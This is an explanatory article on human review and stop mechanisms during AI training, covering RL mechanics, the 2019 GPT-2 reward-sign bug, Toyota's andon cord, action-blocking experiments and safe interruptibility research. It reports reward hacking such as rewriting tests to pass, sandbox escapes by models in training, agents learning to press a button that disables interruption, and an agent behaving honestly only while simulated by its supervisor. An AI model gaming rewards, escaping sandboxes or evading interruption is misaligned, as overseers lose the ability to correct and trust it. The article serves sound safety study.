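# Human review of model outputs during training, and the power to stop a training run

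## What does it mean to watch a model while it is being trained?

Human review during training is a safety practice in AI development in which people read some of a model's outputs while it is still being trained, and someone has the power to stop the training run if the outputs look wrong. This differs from testing a finished model or moderating a product that already has customers, because the model under review will be slightly different an hour later. A training run is one continuous job that changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Engineers can halt the job and resume it.

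How much people can achieve by watching a model during training depends on when the model produces anything they could read and on what exactly stops when someone orders a halt.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers build a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the training software feeds the model enormous amounts of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The average error is called the loss. For a single token it equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Reviewers have little behavior to review at this stage, because the model takes no actions and an engineer who wants to know what it would write has to load a saved copy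 and prompt it.

Next, the model usually learns by imitating worked examples, and then it goes through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces outputs, a grader scores each one, and the software makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers can read worked examples before using them, but they can't read all the RL data in advance because, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model generates part of it during training. Later outputs will come from versions of the model that don't exist yet, so anyone who wants to know what the model is training on has to look during the run.

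### One step of reinforcement learning

When a model is learning to repair broken programs, for example, the software draws a batch of tasks, and the current model makes a group of attempts at each one, say eight. Researchers call this part of the training step the rollout, and each attempt is a sample. If the model only writes text, a sample is a piece of text, but a model that can use tools may open files, run tests, read the errors and try again in a single attempt. The full record of such an attempt, including the model's reasoning, is a transcript.

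Then a grader scores each attempt. People are too slow to do this inside the loop, so the grader is usually software. It may be a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or an ordinary program that checks the result. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model called Mellum 2, gives a reason for using a program. Every task in the model's RL data had an unambiguous check, so the developers could avoid the noise of a reward model.

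The software next turns scores into advantages, which measure how much better an attempt was than its siblings. In GRPO, a widely used method that the Mellum 2 developers adapted, the advantage of attempt *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Suppose two of the eight attempts pass the tests and score 1, while six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update changes the parameters to make the model more likely to produce what it did in the passing attempts and less likely to produce what it did in the failing ones. If all eight fail, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

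The formula does not depend on how an attempt passed. One of the two successes could have repaired the program while the other rewrote the tests so that anything would pass. If the grader only runs the tests, both get +1.73.

The updated model then generates the next batch. Every so often the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters from which a run can restart. A new stage of training can also start from a checkpoint saved in the previous one. The Mellum 2 developers ran RL from two different checkpoints and ended with two models.

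Even a short training run can produce thousands of transcripts. *MOLT* (2026), which describes a software framework for this kind of training, reports a run on a model of 753 billion parameters that used 256 processors for the training side alone and lasted only 28 updates. In another run, on a smaller model that operates a desktop computer, each update used 128 attempts. At that rate, 28 updates would produce 3,584 transcripts, with screenshots. These transcripts may not be kept. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that standard practice is to discard the samples after the round of updates that used them, leaving only the parameters at the end. A reviewer who arrives after the run can therefore read only what the team chose to log.

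### What there is to look at

The cheapest thing to watch is a dashboard of curves. In pretraining the main one is the loss. In RL it is the average reward, which *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the usual measure of how good the current model is. Practitioners add others as warning signs. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists drift in the length of outputs and the distance between the current model and a frozen copy of the one the run started from. That distance is the KL divergence, the average over the current model's samples of

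log π_now(sample) − log π_start(sample),

where π is the probability that each version gives to the sample. It is large when the current model often writes things that the starting model would hardly ever have written. It can show that a model has moved a long way, though not whether it has moved somewhere bad.

A run can go wrong while these curves look fine, for two fairly simple reasons. One is that the reward curve plots the grader's scores, which are only a stand-in for what the developers wanted. Reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the task was meant to require, makes the curve go up. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to failed RL runs, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This is one engineer's experience on one or a few processors, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens at a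 large company, but a weak grader can cause this problem in a run of any size.

Averaging is the other reason. Imagine 10,000 attempts with a mean score of 0.60, including five in which the model found someone's password and used it to finish the task. If those five scored 1 instead of 0, they raised the mean by only 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a chart. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection* proposes a partial remedy for a related problem, which is to judge a checkpoint by its results on the hardest share of recent samples instead of on all of them. But the inputs are still rewards and the model's own probabilities, so this method would also miss an attempt that earned full marks by using a stolen password.

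A person or a program has to read the samples. Short texts are easy to review, but transcripts of tool use are harder, because an action that looks harmless alone can be part of a break-in. A monitor is software, often another model, that inspects a model's activity and raises alerts. OpenAI built its monitor for long-running agents to review the whole sequence of actions for such patterns. At the frontier, alerts may be the most common thing for a person to look at. The outline of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places four automated layers before the human response, so the person reads what the software has selected.

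### The people who look

"Human review" covers several jobs, and they give very different views of a run.

Labelers are people, often contractors, whom developers pay to rate or compare samples. They are the most numerous readers of model output and probably the worst placed to stop a training run. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that a developer typically signs a contract with a data vendor, perhaps for six weeks and around $500,000 at the small end, and the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches. The labelers see outputs from a checkpoint or a closely related model, so they are not watching a live run. They mark which of two answers is better, often on a scale of five or eight points, and the developer commonly reduces this to a win or loss. Lambert points out that a comparison can be useful for training even when both answers are wrong. This is a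 sensible way to teach preferences, but it gives a labeler who finds both answers alarming no obvious way to report it. An early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces did let labelers add notes.

Researchers read transcripts to find out whether the model is learning what they intended. They know the task and the grader, so they are the most likely to recognize cheating. How much they read depends on how much time they have.

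On-call engineers are normally responsible for keeping the training run going. Their alarms alert them to crashed machines, stalled processors or sudden jumps in the loss. An agent that quietly breaks the rules to complete its task sets off none of these alarms.

Staff who answer safety alerts have a different duty. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In a small laboratory, one person may do all of these jobs. Anyone who reads samples or transcripts to look for problems is a reviewer, whatever their job title.

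### Four things that people call a pause

News reports tend to use "pause" for several actions that have different effects, and a developer can take any of them without the others.

Halting a run stops further changes to the parameters, either temporarily or permanently. A pause, strictly speaking, is a halt that the developer intends to be temporary. One way to halt an RL run is to cut off the job's access to the model's output, since every training step needs fresh samples. OpenAI's Control Room, a central stop system that the company announced in November 2026, works this way. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the stopped job's process may keep running without model output. A halt leaves the model as it was at that moment, including any bad habits it had already learned.

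Rolling back removes an unwanted habit by returning the model to an earlier checkpoint and discarding what it has learned since. The developer loses the computing time spent after that checkpoint and has to work out when the habit began, which may be well before anyone noticed it.

A developer can cut off a model's tools, for example by blocking network access or stopping the software from executing the model's code. The model can still produce output and training can continue, but the output can do less. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access.

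Withholding a finished model is a decision about release, made after the run is over and the parameters have stopped changing. *Managing frontier AI risk* mentions both pausing internal training and holding back a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding protects customers and anyone they might harm, but it comes too late to affect what happened during training. A halt to training need not affect products. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products were continuing.

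### How a model can do harm before its release

For a long time there was little reason to fear a training run. A language model in training wrote text, a grader scored it, and nothing outside the computer changed. If something went wrong, the developer lost some computing time and got a spoiled model, which it could delete. In 2019, a coding mistake at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward, and the result was a model that wrote obscene text. On this view, the danger begins at release, so a developer can reasonably put most of its safety checks there.

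The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still ties safeguards mainly to deployment. A model that reaches the framework's "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before it is deployed. At the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The exception matters when the model can use tools. In the RL step described above, the model acts during the first part, while it is producing samples. By the time the grader assigns a score, any commands have already run and any network requests have already gone out. The update and the checkpoint come later still. A reviewer who reads the finished transcript can halt the run or roll it back to keep the model from learning from what it did, but neither will restore a file the model deleted on someone else's server.

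Developers therefore run such models in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to confine the effects, but sandboxes can fail. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions. In July, the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training because alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend, is less certain at that stage.

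Between training and release, a model may already be in use inside the company, which the word "unreleased" tends to hide. Once a model has passed review for internal use, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same post, lists what they may let it access: the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Withholding the model from the public leaves that access in place unless the company removes it separately.

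## Where did the idea of a stop cord for reviewers come from?

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues proposed giving reviewers a stop cord after their model learned to write obscene text in 2019. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), is mostly about other things and describes the accident in one paragraph near the end. That paragraph omits a good deal, but the rest of the paper has enough detail to work out how the model went wrong and whether a labeler could have stopped it.

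### The run nobody was watching

The researchers worked at OpenAI with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which could already continue a piece of text. In one experiment, they wanted its continuations to be happier. They gave it a short excerpt from a book, and it added roughly one sentence. Labelers hired through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, read an excerpt with four possible continuations and chose the most positive one.

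The researchers then trained a reward model to predict those choices. It gives each continuation a score r, and the predicted chance that a labeler picks continuation b is

e^r(b) / (sum of e^r over all four).

If the four scores are 1, 0, 0 and −3, the chances are about 57%, 21%, 21% and 1%. Sexually explicit text should get a very low score, because labelers were instructed to treat it as strongly negative and not to choose it even if it was cheerful.

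In the RL stage, the model wrote two million continuations and the reward model scored them. Before one such run, someone reorganized the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The authors were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's andon cord could have prevented this, "by allowing any labeler to stop a problematic ..." OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), repeats the account almost word for word.

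"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" says that labelers gave explicit text "very low ratings", but a labeler who picks the best of four samples doesn't rate anything. An earlier version of the system asked for ratings from 1 to 10, so the accident may date from then, or the wording may just be loose.

### Why the text stayed fluent

A reversed reward normally ruins a language model in an obvious way. To see why this one didn't, it helps to look at the full reward, which had two parts:

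R = r − β log(π/ρ).

π is the probability that the current model gives to a continuation, and ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gave it. The second part takes points away for drifting from the original, and β sets the size of this penalty. The average of log(π/ρ) over the model's samples is the KL divergence described earlier. Without the penalty, the model produces strings of words that score well but make no sense. A test with the penalty switched off produced continuations such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

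The best possible model under this reward has a simple form. Let π* be the distribution proportional to ρ·e^(r/β), with Z the sum that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the average reward gives

average R = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the current model, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the average reward is highest when π equals π*. This ideal model takes the original's probabilities and multiplies each by e^(r/β), which favors text that labelers like.

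If the bug had reversed the whole expression, the reward would have been −r + β log(π/ρ), and the model could have gained an almost unlimited number of points by moving away from the original model. For example, suppose it learned to always write a particular string of 24 tokens, each of which had a one-in-a-million chance under the original model. Then log(π/ρ) would be about 332, which adds 166 points at β = 0.5. Because r was scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's text, those 166 points would far outweigh the labelers' preferences. The model would write gibberish, and anyone who glanced at it would know that something had broken.

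But the authors report that the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and that the model was still being pulled toward natural language. The likeliest reading is that the penalty flipped twice, once on its own and once as part of R, and so ended up the right way round. Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a script for a popular video, reconstructs it the same way and notes that OpenAI never revealed the exact details. The reward was then −r − β log(π/ρ), and the ideal model became

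π proportional to ρ·e^(−r/β).

This is fluent text of the kind labelers liked least.

An invented example with only two possible continuations shows how strong the effect is. The original model writes a pleasant one 99% of the time and an obscene one 1% of the time, the reward model scores them +1 and −3, and β is 0.5. With the correct sign, the weights are 0.99 × e² ≈ 7.3 and 0.01 × e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.00002, so the obscene continuation appears about three times in a million. With the sign of r reversed, the weights are 0.99 × e⁻² ≈ 0.13 and 0.01 × e⁶ ≈ 4.03, so it appears about 97% of the time.

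A larger β would have held the model back. At β = 2, the same obscene continuation rises only to about 7%. But the researchers wanted the model to change, and for the sentiment task they had the software adjust β to keep the KL divergence near 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If a model writes only one kind of text and otherwise behaves as before, its divergence is log(1/p), where p is the share of the original's output that was of that kind. Ten nats corresponds to a p of about 1 in 22,000, so a model could write only text of a kind that the original produced once in 22,000 attempts and still be on target. If the faulty run used this setting, its chart of KL divergence would have looked normal.

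### What the labelers could do about it

Ziegler and colleagues collected labels in two ways. In offline runs, labelers judged only continuations from the original GPT-2, before RL began. In online runs, they kept judging samples from the current model during training, and the software retrained the reward model 19 times. Ziegler and colleagues don't say which kind of run went wrong. They wished a labeler could have stopped it, which suggests an online run. This is only an inference, based on the fact that offline labelers never saw what the changing model wrote.

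The online system could already pause. Before the model's nth continuation, the software required

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number collected before RL began and N is the planned total. Halfway through the run, three quarters of the labels due during RL had to have arrived. If too few had, training waited. So the labelers could have stopped an online run by all going home, but they could not have stopped it by objecting to what they read. The interface sent them an excerpt with four continuations and returned a number from 0 to 3. It had no way to return "something is wrong."

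In an online run with this bug, honest labeling would have made things worse. Each time labelers passed over explicit text, the next reward model would have become better at recognizing it, so the reversed reward would have encouraged it more effectively. Writer's script presents this as what happened that night, though the authors never claimed it did.

The mechanism is still plausible, and it is probably the best argument for a cord. A labeler who can only assign scores cannot correct a fault in how the software uses them.

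### How Toyota's cord works

In Toyota's factories, an andon, originally a Japanese paper lantern, is a signboard with a numbered lamp for each workstation. Toyota UK dates the company's use of it to 1950. At Toyota's Burnaston plant in England, a cord runs the length of the production line. When a worker suspects a defect and pulls the cord, the lamp for that workstation lights up and a team leader comes to help. The whole line stops only if they can't solve the problem in the time allotted for the car to pass through the workstation. A second pull restarts the line once the problem is fixed.

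Pulling the cord doesn't normally stop the line at once, though people often describe it that way. When a reader of Toyota UK's *Andon* asked whether the cord was a line stop or an alert, the company replied that both descriptions were essentially correct. The line also stops only at a fixed position, the end of one complete job. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon*, stopping at any other point would interrupt everyone else mid-job, and they might then assemble something incorrectly.

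All this depends on the team leader. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) emphasizes that leaders are supposed to be available when the process needs support, not making parts every second. In quiet periods they look into the causes of earlier calls.

OpenAI had nobody in that role on the night of the accident, so a cord that just alerted the authors would have worked only if it woke them. Toyota's line stops if nobody solves the problem in time. That default is the most useful part of the design for an unattended training run, and OpenAI's run would have stopped while the authors slept if it had followed the same rule.

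The delay before stopping is less useful in training, because software can halt at the end of an update without spoiling anyone else's work, and engineers can restart from a checkpoint. A mistaken halt leaves computers idle for a while, so a developer can let many people call one. A few extra minutes of training on obscene text would do little harm, because the developer can discard the result, but a model that can act on other computers could do harm in that time that discarding it wouldn't undo.

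### Would a labeler have pulled it?

The labelers in this project often disagreed. When two of them answered the same sentiment question, they chose the same continuation 38% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Two authors agreed 62% of the time. (The main text gives 38% as the agreement between authors and labelers, but the more detailed table in the appendix puts that at 44%.)

These figures come from questions about the original model's text, where a labeler might have to decide which of four ordinary sentences was happiest. People can disagree about that and still all recognize pornography, so the figures are weak evidence against using the cord for such obvious failures. Low agreement is a more serious problem for gradual changes, such as a slow decline in quality, where one labeler's alarm could easily be a matter of taste.

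A labeler would have had more trouble knowing that the explicit text was unusual. The instructions mentioned such text and explained how to handle it, so seeing one explicit continuation was part of the job. Four explicit continuations of an innocent opening would be much stronger evidence of a problem. If the original model wrote explicit text 1% of the time, to take a hypothetical rate, and the four samples were independent, this would happen by chance once in 100 million questions. A freelancer wouldn't know the real rate, but could follow a written rule to pull the cord when all four continuations were explicit and the opening was not. This would work only if the labeler saw samples from the current model, which doesn't happen in offline runs.

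If any labeler could stop the run and one answer in 1,000 led to a mistaken pull, a run with 5,000 labels would stop five times and one with 60,000 labels would stop 60 times. Toyota's system has a milder option. O'Reilly's *Glossary of Major Terms*, from a book on the Toyota Production System, describes a yellow light for calling help and a red one for stopping the line. A labeler's pull could likewise call someone to check, and the run would stop if a second labeler agreed or nobody answered. It is unclear whether freelancers would risk pulling the cord.

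The same paper also describes a failure for which labelers would not have pulled a stop cord, because they saw nothing wrong. In the summarization experiments, the authors wanted real summaries, but the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred even a crude baseline, which copied the first three sentences, to summaries written by people in 97% of cases for Reddit posts and 89% for news articles. The authors suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it was quick.

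### Would software have caught it sooner?

An automated check that takes seconds would almost certainly have caught this particular bug. Before training starts, a program could run one cheerful continuation and one obscene one through the full reward calculation, and block the run if the obscene one scored higher. At that point the current model is identical to the original, so log(π/ρ) is zero and R should equal r. In the earlier example, the correct code would give +1 and −3, and the faulty code −1 and +3.

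Software could also have caught the problem during the run. The model learned from batches of 1,024 continuations, and a simple filter could have checked each batch for sexual words immediately, whereas a labeler's answer typically took about 30 minutes to come back, according to OpenAI. In online runs, the researchers also regularly gave labelers two continuations from the original model and two from the current one, to see how often the current one won. A low win rate could have triggered an alarm. If careless labelers chose the obscene model's text 20% of the time, it would win about 20 of 100 comparisons, while a model no better or worse than the original would win about 50, give or take 5. The labelers' disagreements largely average out, and the software could halt the run without any labeler having to decide that something was wrong.

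Code review might also have helped. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of the accident, one participant argues that an extra hour spent reading the code could have prevented it. But minus signs are easy to miss. Ziegler and colleagues' formula for training the reward model lacks one, so the loss as printed gets larger as the predictions improve. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a careful reconstruction of the code OpenAI released, adds the KL term in its worked example where the paper's formula subtracts it. These seem to be errors in the write-ups rather than the code, since the reconstruction closely matched OpenAI's original learning curves.

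Others in the discussion expected people to notice a reversed reward early and switch the system off. One had made the mistake many times and found that the system usually failed to learn. GPT-2, however, had already learned to write from internet text, so the reversed reward only had to bring out something it could already do. People could probably have seen the problem early on, but everyone was asleep.

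Toyota's history supports the case for an automatic check. The company traces the idea of the cord to its founder's looms, including one from 1896 that stopped by itself when a thread broke. Toyota says its aim was to free people from standing over machines, and the self-stopping machine and the worker's cord both follow the same principle. Like a broken thread, a reversed sign is a fault that an engineer can describe in advance and build a device to detect. A labeler with a cord is more useful for faults that nobody thought to describe.

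That labeler has to be there while the model is training, and the authors' other recommendations made this less likely. They had found online labeling hard to run because a bug in any part broke the whole system, and they often discovered drops in label quality only after a run had ended. They therefore planned to collect labels in batches and keep the reward model fixed while the language model trained. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a follow-up, describes separate stages: collect the preferences, train the reward model, then run RL. This made the software simpler and the labels better, but the people who were supposed to hold the cord had finished their work before the run began.

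## What happens when a person can block every action during training?

A labeler who can stop a training run reads text the model has already written. Two years before the accident at OpenAI, four researchers at Oxford and Stanford tried a stricter arrangement, in which a person watched an agent learn and could block each action before it took effect. They wanted to know whether an agent could learn by trial and error without ever making certain mistakes (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017, *Trial without Error*). Their agents played Atari video games and were tiny by today's standards, so the experiment is dated, but its estimate of how much human labor constant watching takes is still useful.

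### How the scheme worked

An ordinary RL agent learns that an action is disastrous by taking it. To prevent this, the researchers put a person between the agent and the game. At each step, the agent saw the state of the game, s, and proposed an action, a. The person let acceptable actions through. If an action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of the usual reward. The software recorded every pair (s, a) and whether the person had blocked the action.

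Two of the authors did the human review, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. After about four and a half hours, the researchers paused the game and used the records of their decisions to train a "Blocker", a small image classifier that imitated those decisions. They set its threshold low to miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting some false alarms. The Blocker then took over and stayed in place throughout the next 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed.

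Atari games involve no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not die on the first level. The researchers chose catastrophes that a single different action could prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier. A break-in made up of harmless-looking commands would also be harder to prevent by changing one action at the last moment.

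### Where it succeeded and where it failed

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000, but did not achieve the goal of zero deaths.

The researchers also tested whether a penalty would be enough without the block. It reduced catastrophes, but the agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, this seems to happen because the agent forgets. Once it has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it stops seeing examples of what happens there, and later updates can undo what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and 0.3, so an hour of good behavior did not mean that a person could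 safely stop supervising it. The agent attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 games while it was still learning and 3 per 1,000 when the researchers switched learning off. When they also made it always choose its most probable action, it attempted none.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could die in many ways, and dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first level, where it earned more points than it could on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing like this, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

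The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels on the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker. After retraining, the death rate was 20 times lower. Labeling mistakes therefore seem to have caused much of the failure, even though the labelers had designed the experiment. By contrast, the Pong Blocker, which only had to recognize one strip of the screen, stopped every catastrophe, even for an agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

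### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat.

Here t_human is the average time a person takes to judge one observation, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. The remaining quantity, ρ, is the number of observations a person has to judge for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t_human was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N_cat was 120, so

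C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

This took little human time because a new agent constantly tries catastrophic actions. People have to watch a better-behaved agent for longer to collect examples of what it must not do. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophic actions, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples to teach a classifier about one strip of the screen would have taken 9.6 million seconds. That is about 111 days around the clock, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

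The paper's harder case was the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. The paper estimates that a person would have to watch for at least a year. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years without sleep. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which the paper treats as the limit of human speed, it would take 116 days.

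A shorter conference version gives a more favorable comparison. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) say that labeling 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and that watching all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At 10,000 frames an hour, it would take 500 hours. The 125-hour figure is correct only if the person judged one frame in four, which is plausible because the agent chose an action only once every four frames.

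N_cat is hard to know before an experiment, so the formula is easier to use afterward. In Road Runner, the researchers did not discover that their examples were inadequate until the agent started dying again. The formula also assumes that a person can judge an observation at a glance, but people can rarely judge a long transcript of tool use that quickly.

Saunders and colleagues suggested ways to save labor, such as having the agent seek out catastrophes early (perhaps in a simulation) or calling the person only when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. But the software that decides when to call must never miss a new danger, which is close to the problem the person was there to solve.

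The main practical difference between blocking actions and halting a run is how much review each requires. Blocking can prevent even the first harmful action while training continues, but a person or a program has to judge every action in time to stop it. Halting a run only requires a person to notice trouble at some point, but it can't prevent what the model did before then. People cannot approve every action in a frontier training run, so at that scale software has to do the blocking, and people can only halt the run.

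### What robotics added

Live human intervention has had more success in robotics, where a single robot arm moves slowly enough for a person to follow. In these systems, the person usually takes the controls and demonstrates a better action. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, robots trained this way reached a 100% success rate on nearly all its tasks, which included inserting computer memory and assembling a timing belt. People intervened less as training went on.

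Much of the work from 2026 concerns what the robot should learn from an intervention. RLIF, an older method described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), treats the moment a person steps in as a negative reward, so the person's own correction need not be very good. *Res-HIL* (2026) also uses the timing of interventions to shape the reward. But *GAINS* (2026) points out that human interventions are often late, inconsistent or noisy. For humanoid robots, which are difficult to operate remotely, *ROVE* (2026) treats human corrections as a mixture of good and bad.

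Another problem arises when a person takes over from a failing robot and completes the task, because a simple learning rule may credit the robot's earlier mistakes with the success. According to the survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a system called TORL-VLA prevents this by not counting success after a takeover in favor of the robot's earlier actions.

Other researchers are trying to free the person from watching. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely people can supervise training, and they try to do without live supervision. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a learned module, more capable than the earlier Blocker it resembles, that predicts when an attempt is going badly and takes over, leaving a person to handle what it can't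 fix. But fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean less human work. The survey notes that people may spend the time they save on labeling outcomes, auditing results and maintaining the automatic checkers.

These projects mostly aim to make robots learn faster. A high success rate at inserting a memory stick is weak evidence that a person or a module would catch a rare disaster.

### Does being stopped change what an agent learns?

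Saunders and colleagues wanted their agents to learn from being blocked, so they added a penalty for blocked actions. Sometimes it is better if an agent doesn't learn from being stopped, because it might learn to avoid the person who can stop it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains during a trip outside, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the expected reward for a trip outside from 1 to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended to teach it.

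They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't have this lasting effect. However often people have stopped it, it should learn the behavior that would be best if nobody ever stopped it again. It should neither resist interruptions nor seek them out.

Their method is to make an interruption look like the agent's own choice. When the operator presses the button, the software temporarily replaces the agent's usual policy (its rule for choosing actions) with another, such as "stop moving". Whether the agent then learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic RL algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the old estimate toward a target. For Q-learning the target is

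r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

and for Sarsa it is

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whatever the agent goes on to do. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, including one that an operator forces on it.

Suppose an episode in the warehouse ends after one box and γ is 0.9. Q-learning gives going outside a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the best action there is to carry a box. Sarsa learns from what happened, which was a shutdown half the time, so its value is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45. Sorting is worth 0.6, so after the same rain and shutdowns, the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by computing its target with an action drawn from its own policy, even when the operator has forced a different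 one.

If the software recorded a shutdown as the result of trying to carry a box, the value of carrying would fall to 0.5, and Q-learning would keep the robot indoors too.

The proof also makes strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage. Rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, so the button can't be perfectly reliable during learning. A robot that people always stopped in one place would never learn what else it could do there. In one schedule that the proof allows, the chance that a press works is 1 − c/log t after t steps, with c between 0 and 1. If c is 1, about 7% of presses still fail after a million steps. The guarantee holds only in the limit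 of endless learning, and the paper left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could have the same property.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the idea with small neural networks. Each agent had to cross a square where it had a 50% chance of being stopped, but it could take a longer path and press a button that disabled the interruption. Rainbow, an agent based on Q-learning, ignored the button, while A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press it. Rainbow's good behavior depended on a small change to the code that made it learn from the action the interruption forced on it, not the one it had proposed.

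In one test from *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), a supervisor simulated an agent before letting it act for real and aborted the task if it cheated in the simulation. Q-learning cheated in both settings and kept getting caught. An evolutionary method, which searches for whatever policy earns the most reward, learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat afterward in all 100 runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable because it makes the flaw in its reward obvious. But it also keeps trying to cheat, so it always needs supervision.

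### What this means for halting a language-model run

Orseau and Armstrong's theorem doesn't cover the usual ways of training language models. GRPO, the RL method described earlier, adjusts the policy directly, as A2C does, and a language model doesn't try every possible action in every possible state even once.

The theorem is mostly unnecessary when someone halts training from outside. If an engineer stops the whole job and discards the unfinished attempts, the software doesn't update the model on them, so the model learns nothing about the halt from RL. This holds for any learning algorithm, as long as the halted attempts stay out of the training data.

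Stopping individual attempts is riskier, and deleting the stopped attempts does not remove the risk. *Safely Interruptible Agents* warns of this in a footnote, and the forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which one option is worth 1/2 on average and another 1/3, ignoring the discount. If people interrupt the bad outcomes of the worse option and delete those episodes, only its good outcomes remain. It then appears to be worth 2/3, so the agent chooses it and is interrupted more often.

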